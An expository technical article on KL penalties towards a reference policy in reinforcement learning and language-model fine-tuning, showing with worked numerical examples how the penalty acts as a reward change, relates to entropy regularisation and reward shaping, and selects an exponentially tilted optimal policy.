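# KL penalties towards a reference policy in reinforcement learning, and how they act as a change to the reward

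## Policies, rewards and relative entropy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to take actions that earn a high numerical reward. A KL penalty reduces that reward, and the reduction grows as the program's behaviour departs further from a given way of behaving. The departure is measured by relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The idea comes from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning language models in 2019.

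One can include the KL penalty in the learner's objective as a separate term that depends on the whole distribution of behaviour, or subtract it from the reward for each action. The two approaches are interchangeable for many purposes, but explaining where they differ requires a few definitions.

### One choice, then many

In a single decision, a learner in state s picks an action a and receives a number, the reward r(s, a). A policy, π, is the rule by which it picks, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Policies are usually random, so the natural measure of a policy is its expected reward, the average of r(s, a) with each action weighted by its probability. Suppose the only two actions are heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0. A policy that picks heads nine times in ten has an expected reward of 0.9.

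Most problems involve a sequence of decisions, in which an action also changes later situations. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses this to distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary prediction, since a good decision may reduce reward now but increase it later. The goal is therefore to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. The expected return of a policy is the average return over the trajectories it produces, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

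Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two ways to fit a language model into this scheme. In the token-level view, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the old text with that token added to the end. In the other view, the prompt is the state and the entire response is one action, which earns one reward. Both views give a response the same probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Lambert notes that practitioners nearly always set γ to 1 for language models, since the reward scores the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to discount parts of it.

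### Relative entropy

Fix a state and compare two policies there: the learner's own, π, and a reference policy, π_ref, which stays fixed or changes only slowly. For any one action, the log-ratio log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is positive if the learner takes that action more often than the reference does, and negative if it takes it less often. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the learner's own actions:

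KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

Relative entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is an average under π, so it can be estimated by sampling from π. For language models, the method in Lambert's *Lecture 10* is to generate text with the policy, score the same tokens under both models, and take the difference in log-probability.

Two coins show most of its properties. Let π come up heads with probability 0.9 and π_ref with probability 0.5. The log-ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for heads and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for tails, so

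KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats.

Now swap the roles, with the fair coin first and the biased coin second:

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.511 nats.

The two answers differ, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, although people often call it one. It measures the average evidence that each flip of the biased coin gives for the biased coin over the fair one, which here is 0.368 nats. Ten flips give about 3.7 nats on average, or odds of roughly 40 to 1.

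A single log-ratio can be negative, as the one for tails is, but the average never is. The proof needs only the fact that log x ≤ x − 1. Summing over the actions that π takes,

−KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π log(π_ref/π) ≤ Σ π (π_ref/π − 1) = Σ π_ref − 1 ≤ 0.

The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. It is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the reference never takes. For example, if π_ref always lands heads and π is a fair coin, the term for tails is 0.5 × log(0.5/0), which is infinite. Actions that only the reference takes do not have this effect. If π always lands heads and π_ref is a fair coin, the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

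The order of the two arguments determines what the divergence penalizes. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), penalizes the learner for taking actions that the reference rarely takes, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), penalizes it for failing to take actions that the reference takes often. If the learner takes an action half the time and the reference takes it once in a thousand, that action adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1 nats, to the reverse KL. If the two probabilities are swapped, the action adds the same 3.1 nats to the forward KL, and its term in the reverse KL is close to zero.

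Reverse KL gives a policy only a small penalty for narrowing to part of the reference policy's behaviour, but the penalty is not zero. The terms for the abandoned actions are exactly zero, but their probability has to go to other actions, where the log-ratio rises. If the policy keeps a share *s* of the reference's probability, in the original proportions, the total penalty is ln(1/*s*). Dropping half of the behaviour therefore gives a penalty of 0.693 nats, and dropping 99 per cent gives 4.6 nats. An appendix to *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, says that a policy under reverse KL can collapse onto a single mode "without penalty", which is true of the abandoned actions' terms but not of the sum.

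Reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that these labels fit when the learner can only produce a restricted family of distributions, such as a single bell curve, and so can't match its target. With a flexible family, minimising either direction brings the learner close to the whole target. The paper also points out that when a reward is added, the choice of direction changes the target itself, so intuitions about fitting a fixed target don't carry over directly. In practice, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL when training a small language model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the model more random than was useful. From here on, "KL divergence" means KL(π‖π_ref) unless stated otherwise.

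### The penalised objective

The penalised learner maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π means the average under π, and β, the penalty strength, is the price in reward units of one nat of divergence. (Over a sequence of actions the charges accumulate.) With β at zero the reference policy drops out and ordinary reward maximisation remains.

People use the penalty because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what its designers care about, and an unconstrained policy may exploit the errors, as Bista warns of learned reward models. The reference policy is usually already competent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), staying near it keeps the learner close to the region that the reward model's training data covered and where the language is still reasonable.

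The coin game shows the trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence from the reference policy. Heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0, and the reference policy is a fair coin. The table gives J for three policies at three values of the KL penalty coefficient.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
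| Heads 90% | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always heads | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

When the KL penalty coefficient is small, the policy that always picks heads scores highest of the three. When the coefficient is 1, the policy that picks heads 90 per cent of the time scores highest, and when it is 2, the reference policy does.

The formula does not depend on where r comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that, for language models, the objective has the same form whether the reward reflects human preferences or an automatic check that an answer is correct. However, Lambert reports that many recent recipes for tool-using models leave out the penalty.

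If the policy can take an action to which the reference gives zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by assuming that the reference gives every possible text a probability above zero. That is a mild assumption for a language model, whose output layer normally gives every token at least a small probability, but log-ratios can still get very large.

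### The policy gradient

A policy with many adjustable parameters, written together as θ, can't try out every setting. It improves by small steps in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is the gradient ∇ with respect to θ. For a single choice the gradient is

∇E_π[r] = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E_π[ r ∇log π ].

The middle step uses the rule ∇log π = ∇π/π to write the gradient as an average over the policy's own actions. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and recording the rewards. The vector ∇log π(a) points in the direction that makes action a more likely, and the reward scales this vector. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and the simplest is REINFORCE.

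The first equality assumes that r(a) does not depend on θ. This is true of an ordinary reward, but not of one with a log-ratio subtracted, because log π(a) depends on θ.

The argument is nearly the same for a sequence, with the return in place of the single reward. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy and environment factors, and only the policy factors depend on θ, so the gradient of the trajectory's log-probability is the sum of ∇log π(a_t|s_t) over the steps t.

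One property of ∇log π does a great deal of work in this subject. Its average under π is zero:

E_π[∇log π] = Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σₐ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

A policy's action probabilities sum to one, so no change to its parameters can make every action more likely at once. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, on policy optimisation, calls this the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma because its author found no standard name for it.

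In the coin game, let θ be the log-odds of heads. At a heads probability of 0.9, ∇log π is 0.1 for heads and −0.9 for tails, so its average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Adding 10 to both rewards, so that heads earns 11 and tails 10, therefore leaves the expected gradient at 0.09. But the individual samples now vary widely, with heads giving +1.1 and tails −9. Subtracting the average reward of 10.9 from each sample's reward keeps the mean at 0.09 and cuts the variance from about 9.2 to about 0.06.

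The number subtracted there is called a baseline in policy-gradient methods. It can be any quantity that depends only on the state. OpenAI says the most common choice is the value of the state, and Lambert describes a simpler one for language models, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

The zero-average property holds only if the samples come from π itself, a condition that is easy to violate in real systems. Suppose the learner's coin gives heads with probability 0.9, but the flips come from a coin that gives heads with probability 0.8. The average of ∇log π is then 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, so even a constant reward of 1, which carries no information, would push the learner down towards 0.8. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect drift. They trained a small language model on number puzzles,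 using text generated by deliberately perturbed copies of the model. Training was least stable when every reward was 1 or 0 and most stable when they centred the rewards around the average for each prompt, which is the pattern drift would produce.

The baseline, the reference policy and the "old" policy that generated the current batch of samples are easily confused. The old policy is a recent copy of the learner, and algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compare against it to keep each update small. Lambert warns alongside his PPO code that the log-probabilities stored from the old policy are not necessarily the reference policy's. A baseline is one number per state, the same for every action, so it cancels out of the expected gradient. The penalty built from the reference policy varies by action, so it doesn't cancel, and it changes which policy is best.

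## Rewriting the penalty as part of the reward

The penalised objective, J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subtracts a property of the whole policy from an average of rewards for single actions. But both terms are averages over actions drawn from π, one of the reward and the other of the log-ratio, and the difference between two averages under the same distribution is the average of the differences. Therefore

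J(π) = E_π[ r(a) − β log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) ].

The expression in brackets is the penalised reward. The identity is exact and holds for any reward, any β and any policy with finite divergence from the reference. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) starts from this form and gives the two-term version as equivalent. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) states the same identity for language models, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calls the expression in brackets the "modified reward".

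Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt, and β is 1.

| Response | π_ref | π | Reward | Log-ratio | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.336 | 0.336 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.386 | 0.614 |

The expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.700. The KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.336) + 0.3 × 0.182 + 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.164, so the objective is 0.536. Averaging the last column under π gives 0.5 × 0.336 + 0.3 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.614, which is also 0.536.

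The penalty raises the first response's reward above its raw value because the policy gives that response a lower probability than the reference does. The third response has the highest raw reward, but after the penalty its reward is lower than the second's because the policy already gives it four times the reference's probability.

### A reward that changes with the policy

The last column is arguably not a reward function, because it depends on π as well as on the response. Two policies that give the same response to the same prompt can therefore receive different values for it. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) call this a "parametric reward", meaning one that contains the learner's own parameters, and point out that the usual policy gradient is generally wrong for such a reward.

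The objection is correct, but the two forms of J still have the same value at every policy if the log-ratio is computed from the policy being evaluated.

The gradients are less obvious. Write R for the penalised reward. Both π and R change with θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E_π[R] = E_π[ R ∇log π ] + E_π[ ∇R ].

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats R as independent of θ. The second appears because R depends on θ. Here, r and π_ref don't depend on θ, so ∇R = −β ∇log π. The average of ∇log π under π is zero, so the second term vanishes. A learner can therefore subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward, treat the result as a constant, and run an ordinary policy-gradient method, and its expected gradient will be exactly right. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, reach the same result by differentiating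 the KL divergence directly and finding that its gradient is E_π[ log(π/π_ref) ∇log π ].

In the example, suppose each response has an adjustable score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient for each score is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With the frozen penalised rewards this gives −0.100, 0.084 and 0.015, and differentiating J in full gives the same three numbers. The unpenalised rewards would give −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26, so the penalty removes most of the push towards the third response.

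This result depends on penalising each action by its own log-ratio. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, instead defines a regularised reward by subtracting the whole KL divergence at a state from the reward of every action there. In the example, the rewards become −0.164, 0.836 and 1.836, whose average is again 0.536. This defines the objective equally well, since the average is the same at every policy. But if a learner froze these rewards, the 0.164 subtracted from every response would cancel out like a baseline, leaving a gradient of −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26, as though there were no penalty. Over several steps, the penalties at later states would still affect earlier actions.

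The equivalence does not extend to the policies that maximise each objective. Suppose we treat the last column of the table as a fixed reward function. The second response has the highest value, so the best policy always gives that response and earns 0.818. Under the real objective, this policy has an expected reward of 1 and a divergence of log(1/0.25) = 1.386, so it scores −0.386, compared with 0.536 for the policy used to compute the column.

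The size of the discrepancy has a simple form. Let the frozen log-ratios come from π, and let π′ be some other policy. Subtracting one objective from the other gives

frozen objective at π′ − J(π′) = β KL(π′‖π).

The frozen objective therefore overestimates the true objective everywhere except at π. The error is tiny near π because the divergence has its minimum there, and so its slope is zero, which also explains why the gradients match. The next table shows the effect of moving probability from the first response to the second in increasingly large steps.

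| Policy π′ | Frozen objective | J(π′) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.5363 | 0.5363 | 0 |
| (0.49, 0.31, 0.20) | 0.5411 | 0.5408 | 0.0003 |
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.5844 | 0.5586 | 0.0258 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.8177 | −0.3863 | 1.2040 |

Making the step ten times larger makes the error roughly a hundred times larger. A learner that takes small steps and recomputes the log-ratios after each one is following the gradient of J. Solving each frozen problem to the end doesn't follow that gradient, even if the learner recomputes the log-ratios afterwards. Once the policy always gives the second response, that response's penalised reward is −0.386, while the other two have probability zero and a penalised reward of plus infinity, so the learner would switch away from the second response and never settle.

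No fixed reward can reproduce the penalised problem exactly. With a fixed reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because no policy can do better than always choosing a highest-reward action. *Will it Blend?* (2018), a paper on combining the solutions of several tasks, shows that a problem with a KL penalty may have no optimal deterministic policy. Its example has two actions and a reference that picks each half the time, so a policy that always picks the same action incurs a penalty of β log 2.

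The general reason is that giving a neglected action a small probability reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. If a deterministic policy moves a small probability ε to another action that the reference sometimes takes, the loss of reward is at most proportional to ε. The penalty falls by roughly βε log(1/ε), which is larger than any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. Without the penalty, a constant reward would make every policy optimal, so it wouldn't single out the right one.

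### An entropy bonus and a fixed reward

Only part of the penalised reward changes with the policy. Splitting the logarithm gives

r − β log(π/π_ref) = ( r + β log π_ref ) − β log π.

The expression in parentheses depends on the action and on nothing the learner can change, so it is a reward function in the strictest sense. It pays r, plus an amount for doing what the reference finds likely. (Since log-probabilities are never positive, "pays" here means that likely actions lose little and unlikely ones lose a lot.) The remaining part, −β log π, averages to β times the entropy of the policy, H(π) = −Σ π log π, which measures how spread out its choices are. Hence

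J(π) = E_π[ r + β log π_ref ] + β H(π).

In the example, the fixed rewards are −0.357, −0.386 and −0.996. Their average under π is −0.493, the entropy is 1.030, and the sum is again 0.536.

The entropy term can't be dropped, because the policy that maximises the fixed part alone always gives the first response, while the policy that maximises J mixes all three. The raw reward is highest for the third response, and the frozen penalised reward is highest for the second.

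The split shows that a KL penalty is exactly equivalent to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, an older family of methods that pays the learner a bonus for staying random. Maximising r with a KL penalty towards π_ref is the same problem as maximising r + β log π_ref with an entropy bonus. The two objectives have the same value for every policy, so they have the same optimal policy. *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) derives this while arguing for the KL version, on the ground that plain entropy treats all actions alike and can't express a prior preference for one of them. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the equivalence in the opposite direction. He assumes a uniform prior over actions and notes that this loses no generality, because any other prior can go into the reward.

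As Schulman and colleagues remark, penalising divergence from a uniform reference policy has the same effect as an entropy bonus, up to a constant. If there are K actions and the reference gives each a probability of 1/K, then KL(π‖π_ref) = log K − H(π). The constant is log K, which is about 1.099 nats for three actions.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general rule for exchanging one reference for another. Replace π₀ by π₁, add β log(π₀/π₁) to the reward, and the optimal policy stays the same. The proof for a single action takes one line, because the two logarithms of π₁ cancel:

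r + β log(π₀/π₁) − β log(π/π₁) = r − β log(π/π₀).

The division between the reward and the reference policy is therefore partly a matter of convention. Any reference that gives every action some probability can replace any other such reference if the reward is adjusted to compensate. But a learner with an entropy bonus and the reward r + β log π_ref must still look up the reference's probability for each action it takes.

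In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested what happens when the penalty leaves out the reference policy. They trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text, using a learned reward model. Some runs subtracted β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, and others subtracted only a multiple of log π, which acts as an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the full KL penalty was stable. With only the entropy bonus, all three models quickly overoptimised, meaning that they raised the reward model's score while their summaries got worse. The middle-sized model did no better than its starting point even at learning rates ten and twenty times lower. The smallest did improve at a lower learning rate, but about as much as it did with the entropy bonus set to zero.

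They attribute this to a "restoring force" that the KL penalty supplies and the entropy bonus doesn't. In the split, that force comes from β log π_ref, the only term that distinguishes improbable but sensible text from gibberish. The other term, −β log π, rewards the policy for producing any text to which it assigns low probability.

It also explains why an entropy bonus alone rewards padding, since a longer response has a lower probability. In the full penalty, each extra token also lowers log π_ref, which roughly offsets the gain while the two policies are close. Çağatan and Akgün dealt with this by dividing the entropy term by the length of the response, so the reference is not the only difference between their two sets of runs. They also ran each configuration only once, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six entropy coefficients they tried, which is hard to attribute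 to chance.

An experiment on mathematics supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same three-part form of the objective in an appendix to *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model an entropy bonus for its first 500 training steps, through the reward in one run and through the loss in another, and then removed it. Entropy rose in both runs, but after another 500 steps neither model was more accurate than one trained without the bonus. Because the bonus was temporary, this is evidence against a lasting benefit from early randomness, but only weak evidence about a bonus that stays on throughout training.

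### Potential-based shaping

Adding terms to a reward is an old practice in reinforcement learning called reward shaping, and its best-known theorem describes additions that don't change the optimal policy. Designers shape a reward to guide the learner when the real reward comes late. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how shaping went wrong for Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles.

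In Klassen's toy version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. The bonus raises the total reward for a move forward and a move back from −2 to 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a safe bonus must take. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

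F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the toy version, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step back now loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and the round trip again has a total reward of −2. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving −Φ of the starting state, which no later action can affect. The long-run value of every action available in state s falls by the same Φ(s), so their ranking is unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the reward is changed by any other kind of addition, and nothing more is known about the environment, the policy that is best under the new reward may be worse in the original problem.

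A deviation penalty is not potential-based shaping. If the episode ends after a single decision and the potential is then zero, potential-based shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s), to the reward for every response. The penalty in the three-response example instead adds 0.336, −0.182 and −1.386. Adding the same amount to every response would be useless, because the deviation penalty is meant to make the learner prefer a different policy from the one that maximises r.

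When responses are built token by token, the two are more alike than they look. Let the potential of a partial response be β times the log-probability that the reference gives to the text so far. Each new token then changes the potential by β log π_ref(token), which is exactly the fixed reward from the split above, so without discounting that reward is a potential difference. But in the undiscounted case the theorem also requires the potential to be zero once the episode is over, which would take a final adjustment that cancels everything accumulated so far. The KL penalty makes no such adjustment, so each finished response keeps a total of β log π_ref(response), which differs between responses.

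Potential-based shaping can be combined with a KL penalty. Adamczyk and colleagues show that shaping r in this way also leaves the best policy of the KL-penalised problem unchanged and, building on a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, that no other addition to the reward does so. Fewer changes to the reward therefore preserve the best policy than in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best in the ordinary problem, but with a penalty it is equivalent to halving β, which moves the best policy further from the reference.

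### Why the average has to be under π

The identity worked because the reward and the penalty were averages under the same distribution. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is an average under the reference, so the learner can't estimate it directly from its own samples. In the three-response example, the forward KL equals 0.121. If the learner averaged log(π_ref/π) over its own responses, it would get −0.164, the negative of the reverse KL. Subtracting that average as a penalty would reward the learner for moving away from the reference.

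The remedy is to reweight each sample by π_ref/π, which corrects for how much more or less often the reference would have produced it:

KL(π_ref‖π) = E_π[ (π_ref/π) log(π_ref/π) ].

The weights in the example are 1.4, 0.83 and 0.25, and the weighted average is 0.121, as it should be. But the weights are largest for the responses that the learner has almost stopped giving. If the reference gives a response half the time and the learner gives it once in a thousand, samples from the learner will usually not include that response, and when one does, the response gets a weight of 500.

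Reweighting by π_ref/π gives the right value for the forward KL penalty, but the gradient is wrong if the reweighted term is frozen, that is, held fixed as part of the reward. The reward with the right value is r − β (π_ref/π) log(π_ref/π). The forward KL's gradient is −E_π[ (π_ref/π) ∇log π ], so the frozen reward that gives the right gradient is r + β π_ref/π. With reverse KL, the same reward gives both the right value and the right gradient. The average of β π_ref/π under π is β for every policy, so logging it would not show how large the penalty is. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues make the same point about methods that fit a model to a target distribution by forward KL. The updates in these methods look like policy gradients with the reward P/π, where P is the unnormalised target, but they don't maximise the average of that reward.

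Sampling from the reference changes which terms need importance weights. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the gradients for the forward and reverse penalties when the reference is the old policy that generated the data. The forward penalty needs no weight and contributes a constant β for each sample, but the reward term needs the weight π/π_old. With the reverse penalty, the same weight multiplies a single bracket containing the reward and the log-ratio. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the gradient remains correct when the learner treats the entire weighted bracket as a constant, so the penalty can still be rewritten as part of the reward with off-policy data if the weights are included.

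Any penalty that is an average under π can be put into the reward, but freezing it, or treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, is only correct at every policy if the penalty has a logarithmic form. The chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, is the average of π/π_ref − 1 under π. Like the KL divergence, it can be put into the reward without changing the objective's value at any policy. But its extra gradient term doesn't vanish, and a learner that freezes it gets exactly half of the penalty's true gradient. The extra term vanishes at every policy only if the penalty for an action, as a smooth function of π/π_ref, is a multiple of the log-ratio plus a constant.

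## The policy that the penalised reward selects

The penalised reward changes whenever the policy changes, but a learner following it can settle at exactly one policy. For a single choice, that policy has an explicit formula.

### Completing the divergence

Define the reweighted policy

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Each action starts with its reference probability, gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and is then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. (Some authors read π* as a Bayesian posterior with π_ref as the prior.) To see why this policy is the best one, Schulman and colleagues write out the divergence from an arbitrary policy π to π*:

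β KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ β log π − β log π_ref − r + β log Z ] = β KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r] + β log Z.

The first two terms on the right are −J(π), so

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy and β log Z is its score. Every other policy scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

In the three-response example, with β at 1, the weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.700, 0.25 × e = 0.680 and 0.05 × e² = 0.369. They add up to Z = 1.749, so π* is (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) and the best possible score is log 1.749 = 0.559. The trial policy (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) scored 0.536. Its divergence from π* is

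0.5 log(0.5/0.400) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.389) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.211) = 0.023,

which is the shortfall. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.350, its average reward, and the missing 0.209 is again the divergence from π*.

### Equal rewards at the optimum

When the policy is π*, the penalty β log(π*/π_ref) equals r − β log Z. Subtracting this from the reward r leaves every response with a penalised reward of β log Z.

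| Response | π | Penalised reward at π | π* | Penalised reward at π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0.400 | 0.559 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.818 | 0.389 | 0.559 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.614 | 0.211 | 0.559 |

At π*, the penalised reward r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response, so shifting probability between responses cannot increase J. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives this condition by maximising J with a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then solves it for π to get the formula above.

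When the policy π differs from the optimum π*, the penalised reward of a response is β log Z − β log(π/π*). This is above 0.559 if π gives the response less often than π* does, and below 0.559 if it gives it more often. The third column of the table shows this pattern for the trial policy, which gives the second response much too rarely, the third slightly too rarely and the first too often.

At π*, every response has the same penalised reward, β log Z. A constant reward favours no policy, so the learner stays at π* only because it recalculates the log-ratios after each step. If the policy drifts towards one response, that response's log-ratio rises, its penalised reward falls below the others, and the next small step brings the policy back. If the learner subtracts β log Z as a baseline, the individual gradient samples are also zero at π*, because every sample then has a reward of zero.

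### What the penalty strength does

| β | π* | Expected reward | KL (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.675, 0.266, 0.059) | 0.384 | 0.002 | 0.367 |
| 2 | (0.561, 0.330, 0.109) | 0.548 | 0.052 | 0.443 |
| 1 | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 |
| 0.5 | (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.832 |
| 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 2.000 | 2.993 | 1.700 |

When β is large, π* is close to the reference. Each probability changes by a proportion of roughly (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward. As β grows, the reward gained shrinks like 1/β and the divergence shrinks like 1/β², so smaller departures from the reference gain more reward per unit of divergence.

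When β is small, π* concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative proportions from the reference, because their exponential factors are equal. If the second response also earned 2, then as β approached zero the policy would approach 0.25/0.30 = 83 per cent on the second response and 17 per cent on the third. With β at exactly zero, any mixture of the two would be equally good, so even a tiny penalty determines the proportions when the reward alone does not.

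An action that the reference never takes has probability zero in π* at every β, however high its reward. An action that the reference rarely takes can become likely, but only if its reward is high enough. For example, if all other actions have the same reward, an action that the reference takes once in a million times needs a reward about β log(10⁶), or 13.8β, higher than theirs to become as likely as all of them combined.

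Even if π* favours such a response, the learner has to find it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this difficulty by the largest value of π*/π_ref, which they call the coverage coefficient. In the example it is 4.2 at β = 1 and 10.3 at β = 0.5. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of min(coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β)) samples, where R_max is the highest possible reward. Clever exploration can reduce the number of rewards the learner has to look up, but it can't lower this minimum number of samples.

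### A price or a budget

Instead of penalising divergence, a designer could set a limit κ and maximise expected reward over policies with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ κ. For a single prompt, the two problems have the same solutions. If κ is the divergence of the optimal policy at some β, then any policy within the limit that had higher expected reward would also have a higher J than the optimum, which is impossible. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to a limit of 0.252 nats and β = 0.5 to 1.106 nats. A limit above log 20, or 2.996 nats, has no effect, because it allows the policy that always gives the third response.

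Along this curve of solutions, β is the expected reward gained per extra nat of divergence. When β falls from 1 to 0.5, for example, expected reward rises by 0.574 and the divergence rises by 0.854 nats, a gain of 0.67 per nat.

The correspondence between β and κ depends on the reward, however. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, so it raises the divergence at β = 1 from 0.252 to 1.106 nats. Under a budget of 0.252 nats, doubling the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. For the same reason, a language model trained with one β moves further from the reference on prompts where the rewards of its responses differ more. This is the right solution when the limit is on the average divergence over all prompts, but a separate limit for each prompt would need a separate β for each.

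Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue on these grounds that a single β may be suboptimal, and vary it from one training example to the next. They don't have to train a new model for each value, because the optimum at one β determines the optimum at every other:

π* at β/λ is proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) × (π* at β)^λ.

In the example with λ = 2, squaring the β = 1 policy, dividing by the reference and rescaling gives (0.133, 0.350, 0.517), as in the table. For language models, they apply this calculation token by token, which is approximate, and use the current model in place of the true optimum. Their models did better on chatbot benchmarks than most models trained with a fixed β, which suggests that the approximation is good enough to be useful.

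### The reward that a policy implies

The formula for π* also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + β log Z.

Any policy that takes the same actions as the reference, in whatever proportions, is therefore optimal for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio. The trial policy was a poor fit to rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but it is optimal for rewards of 0, 0.519 and 1.723. These rewards also depend on the reference and on β, and would be twice as large at β = 2.

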